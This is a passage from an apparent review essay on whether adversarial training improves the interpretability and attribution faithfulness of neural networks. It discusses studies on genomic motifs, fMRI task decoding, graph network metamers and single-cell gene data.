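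Results for BERT and similar classifiers may not carry over to much larger language models, and Li and colleagues leave models such as GPT-3 to later work. Elimadi's experiments used GPT-2 Small, a more similar kind of model, but they measured whether a circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right name. A smaller circuit with high faithfulness doesn't guarantee that explanations highlighting words in a prompt will also be faithful.

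## What do genomic, physiological, graph and tabular data show?

Adversarial training might make features more meaningful because robust features match human perception, or because they are more reliably linked to the correct label than faint patterns are. We can't separate these explanations using photographs, because a feature people notice, such as a dog's ear, is also part of what makes the photograph one of a dog. Data such as DNA and gene activity make this possible, because people don't perceive them directly but biologists often know which parts matter. If a match with human perception is essential, adversarial training shouldn't help with such data. If robust features are the ones that determine the label, explanations of the classifier's predictions should move closer to what biologists already know.

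In the few controlled experiments on DNA, gene activity and brain scans, explanations did move closer. The reasons are less clear.

### Planted motifs in DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Biologists train networks to predict whether such a protein binds to a given stretch of DNA. In synthetic data, the experimenter plants known motifs in the sequences, so a good attribution should give its highest scores to the bases (the letters A, C, G and T) that make up those motifs.

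Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, tested neural networks on synthetic DNA. Deeper networks made better predictions on new sequences, but their attributions showed less interpretable patterns. Adversarial training significantly improved the attributions, especially with small training sets. So did regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions, and adding random noise to the data.

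Random noise helped with DNA, unlike in the metamer experiments on sound and images, where random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't help. In DNA, anything that stops a network from fitting accidental patterns may help, since these patterns are a bigger problem in small datasets. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that a network can predict well and still respond so erratically to small changes that its gradients are unstable.

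Another source of noise comes from the way DNA is encoded for networks. Each base becomes four numbers, one per letter, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always add up to 1 in real DNA, but a gradient also covers changes that break this rule.

Suppose the gradient at a position with the base A is (2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0) for A, C, G and T. A can only be replaced by another base, and replacing it with C would change the score by about 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2. The base therefore hardly matters, although its gradient of 2.1 makes it look important. Subtracting the average of 2.0 corrects this, leaving (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0).

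An attacker who may change each of the four numbers by 0.1 can reduce the score by 0.8 by lowering all of them. Without the shared 2.0, the attacker could reduce it by only 0.02. Adversarial training therefore strongly favors removing the shared part, even though it doesn't affect how a linear network ranks real sequences. Attributions could become much cleaner while the network keeps using the same motifs. To measure how much of the improvement comes from this, researchers could subtract the average from the gradients of both the standard and the robust network before comparing them.

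### Does finding the motif make an explanation faithful?

If synthetic sequences are random except for planted motifs, a network that classifies them accurately must use the motifs. An attribution that misses all of them therefore can't be faithful, but finding them doesn't prove that an attribution is faithful. *Beyond Motif Localization* tested five attribution methods on synthetic DNA in which the label depended on rules about the order, spacing or combination of motifs. The methods often located the motifs well but did not reflect the rules. For example, if a sequence is positive only when it contains two particular motifs, an attribution map can highlight both without showing that neither is enough alone. The maps also kept much of their structure as the experimenters gradually randomised the network's parameters, so part of that structure didn't come from what the network had learned.

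Biologists also look for motifs in the network's first layer, whose filters slide along the sequence and respond to short patterns. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) collect the stretches of DNA that activate a filter most, average them and look for the closest known motif. If a filter responds equally to TGACTCA and TGAGTCA, the average is TGA, then C or G, then TCA. This is the known motif of the transcription factor AP-1.

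A network can have learned a motif even if no single filter matches it. Tseng and colleagues point out that ordinary networks usually spread each motif over many filters and layers. They designed a network that penalises filters for responding to the same part of a sequence. On real data for the protein FOXA2, four of its filters had a relevant motif as their closest match, compared with two in an ordinary network.

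Other changes to the architecture also help. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) reports that applying an exponential function after the first-layer filters consistently made them learn readable motifs. Adversarial training is therefore only one way to get readable features from DNA, and the evidence that it does so comes from attributions, not filters.

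Real DNA is harder to use for such comparisons because nobody knows every base that matters. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* proposes checking whether the same patterns recur in the attribution maps of many sequences, as real motifs should, unlike noise. On synthetic data, this consistency correlated strongly with the maps' quality. The same check could help compare standard and robust networks on real DNA, although a network that depends on a recurring artefact of the laboratory method would also score well.

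### Brain activity that distinguishes tasks

Brain scans allow a closer comparison with images because their values are continuous. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognise which of seven tasks a person was doing, such as a language or memory task. The inputs were three-dimensional functional MRI maps of brain activity, most of which showed how activity during a task differed from activity in a control condition.

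They first made simple artificial "brains" of 32 by 32 pixels in three classes, A, B and C. Some regions were active in one class, some in two and some in all three. A region that is active in every class can't help tell them apart, so a saliency map shouldn't highlight it. The target for class A was therefore its activity minus the average over the three classes:

| Region active in | Activity in A | Average | Target for A |
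|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A and one other class | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All three classes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One other class only | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Both other classes | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

McClure and colleagues scored each saliency map by its correlation with this target. For an input from one class, such as A, they also calculated the gradient for another, such as B, and compared it with the change in activity that would turn A into B. Every network classified the artificial test data perfectly, but the quality of the maps varied widely. When the active regions shifted slightly from one artificial participant to the next, as they do in real brains, the adversarially trained networks had the best scores.

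The real data came from 965 people, 95 of whom were kept for testing. The attack had an ℓ₂ limit of 95, which allows a change of about 0.1 standard deviations in every voxel (a small cube of the scan) or of a full standard deviation in about 9,000 of them. McClure and colleagues also trained one convolutional network with random noise instead. Accuracy was 98.39% after ordinary training, 98.88% with random noise and 98.07% with adversarial training, with no significant differences. The adversarially trained network did significantly better than either of the others on both measures of map quality.

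This result is stronger evidence for adversarial training than the DNA study because it shows that random noise doesn't work as well, at least in this case. Differences in accuracy also can't explain the result.

One weakness is that the target for the real scans resembles the input, because McClure and colleagues estimated it from each participant's own activity maps. A gradient that partly copies the input could therefore score well, and Etmann and colleagues found that robust image networks tend to have gradients more aligned with their inputs. Copying helps less in the comparison between tasks, where the target also contains activity from a task that the input doesn't show. The robust network's maps also scored better than maps made by multiplying the standard network's gradient by the input, a method that depends heavily on the input.

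High scores show that a map matches the differences between tasks, not that it is faithful. If a network recognised the language task perfectly from one small region, a faithful map would highlight only that region and score poorly.

Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro's *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram* studies adversarial training as a way to make networks more robust and easier to adapt to new datasets, not more interpretable.

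### Metamers of graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In the Cora dataset, for example, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and each node's features record which words the paper contains. A graph network predicts a paper's topic from the features of that paper and its neighbours.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the metamer method to six kinds of graph network on five datasets. They kept the links fixed and changed the node features until the network's first layer responded almost as it did to the original graph. With one standard network on Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to the originals, but 96.4% of the nodes kept their predicted labels.

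To summarise such results, they combined the similarity of the features, S, with the share of unchanged labels, M:

$$\mathrm{CS}=S\,M+(1-S)(1-M)$$

The score is high when similar features get the same labels or different features get different labels. It is about 0.14 in the Cora example because very different features got the same labels.

In the study, adversarial training raised the score more reliably than either replacing the ReLU function or adding connections that skip layers. Making the hidden layer wider also raised the score. A wider layer can store more about its input, so adversarial training may have helped just by making the networks keep more information, as it might have done in the audio networks.

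No people judged the metamers, and cosine similarity is a crude substitute for human judgment. Two papers on the same topic may share few words, so their features can have low cosine similarity even though a person would group them together. On Cora, researchers could convert the features back into words, ask people to name the topic, and compare standard and robust networks as Feather and colleagues did for speech. Xu and colleagues didn't test attributions, so their results don't show whether explanations of graph networks became more faithful.

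### Key genes and the genes they control

In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) studied networks that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. The data form a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. The researchers simulated 2,700 cells of nine types with 1,200 genes, 65 of which they defined in advance as key genes.

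There was no established attack limit for such data, so Sadria and colleagues chose one that clearly reduced the network's accuracy but left the groups of cells recognisable in a two-dimensional plot. Their ε for the one-step attack was 1 to 1.2 per gene, which is about one standard deviation if the data were scaled in the usual way. By comparison, the limit of 4/255 in the ImageNet experiment of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is about 0.07 standard deviations.

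Sadria and colleagues attacked the trained network once, added the 2,700 altered cells to the original ones and retrained the network. They then used six attribution methods to find the most important genes for each cell type. For most types, the methods found more of the key genes after adversarial training. The improvement appeared in almost all types when the researchers ranked genes by how many of the methods put them in the top 20.

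This result doesn't depend on human perception, since nobody can identify a cell type by looking at 1,200 gene measurements. But the main comparison doesn't include a network retrained on randomly altered cells. This matters because retraining also doubled the amount of data, and the DNA experiments showed that random noise can improve attributions too.

Sadria and colleagues also applied adversarially trained networks to real cells from the hippocampus and pancreas of mice. In the hippocampus, 50 of the 59 top genes were already known to matter for the cell type or for the development of neurons in general. This criterion is generous for brain cells, and they don't report how many such genes a standard network would have found. The list for astrocytes, a kind of supporting cell, includes *Gad2*, which is best known as a marker of certain neurons. The network may well use the gene's absence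 to recognise astrocytes. If so, the explanation could be faithful to the network even though the gene doesn't play a role in those cells.

A match with known key genes doesn't show that robust features are the causes of a label. Suppose a regulator gene determines the cell type by switching on a second gene. In that type, the regulator's activity differs from the average by 0.8 standard deviations, and the second gene's by 1.5. With an ε of 1, adversarial training of a linear classifier would drop the regulator and keep the gene it controls. This could easily happen in real cells, where many regulators are active at low levels and hard to measure.

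In synthetic DNA, the planted motif is both the cause of the label and the strongest pattern in the sequence. In brain scans, the activity is an effect of the task, yet adversarial training still improved the maps. The results for all three kinds of data therefore fit the simpler explanation that adversarial training favours strong signals, which often happen to be the ones scientists consider important.

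Researchers could use simulated cells to test directly whether robust features follow a signal's strength or its causal role. In the simulation, the regulators would have weak signals and the genes they control would have strong ones. Researchers could then check which genes the attributions rank highest after adversarial training. If the controlled genes move up and the regulators move down, robust features follow the signal's strength.

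The same problem could be worse in tables, such as medical records. A limit of 1 on changes means something different for age in years than for body temperature in degrees, so the developer has to choose a scale for each column. That choice determines which columns count as strong. With images, developers can be guided by the fact that small pixel changes are nearly invisible, but tables have no comparable guide.
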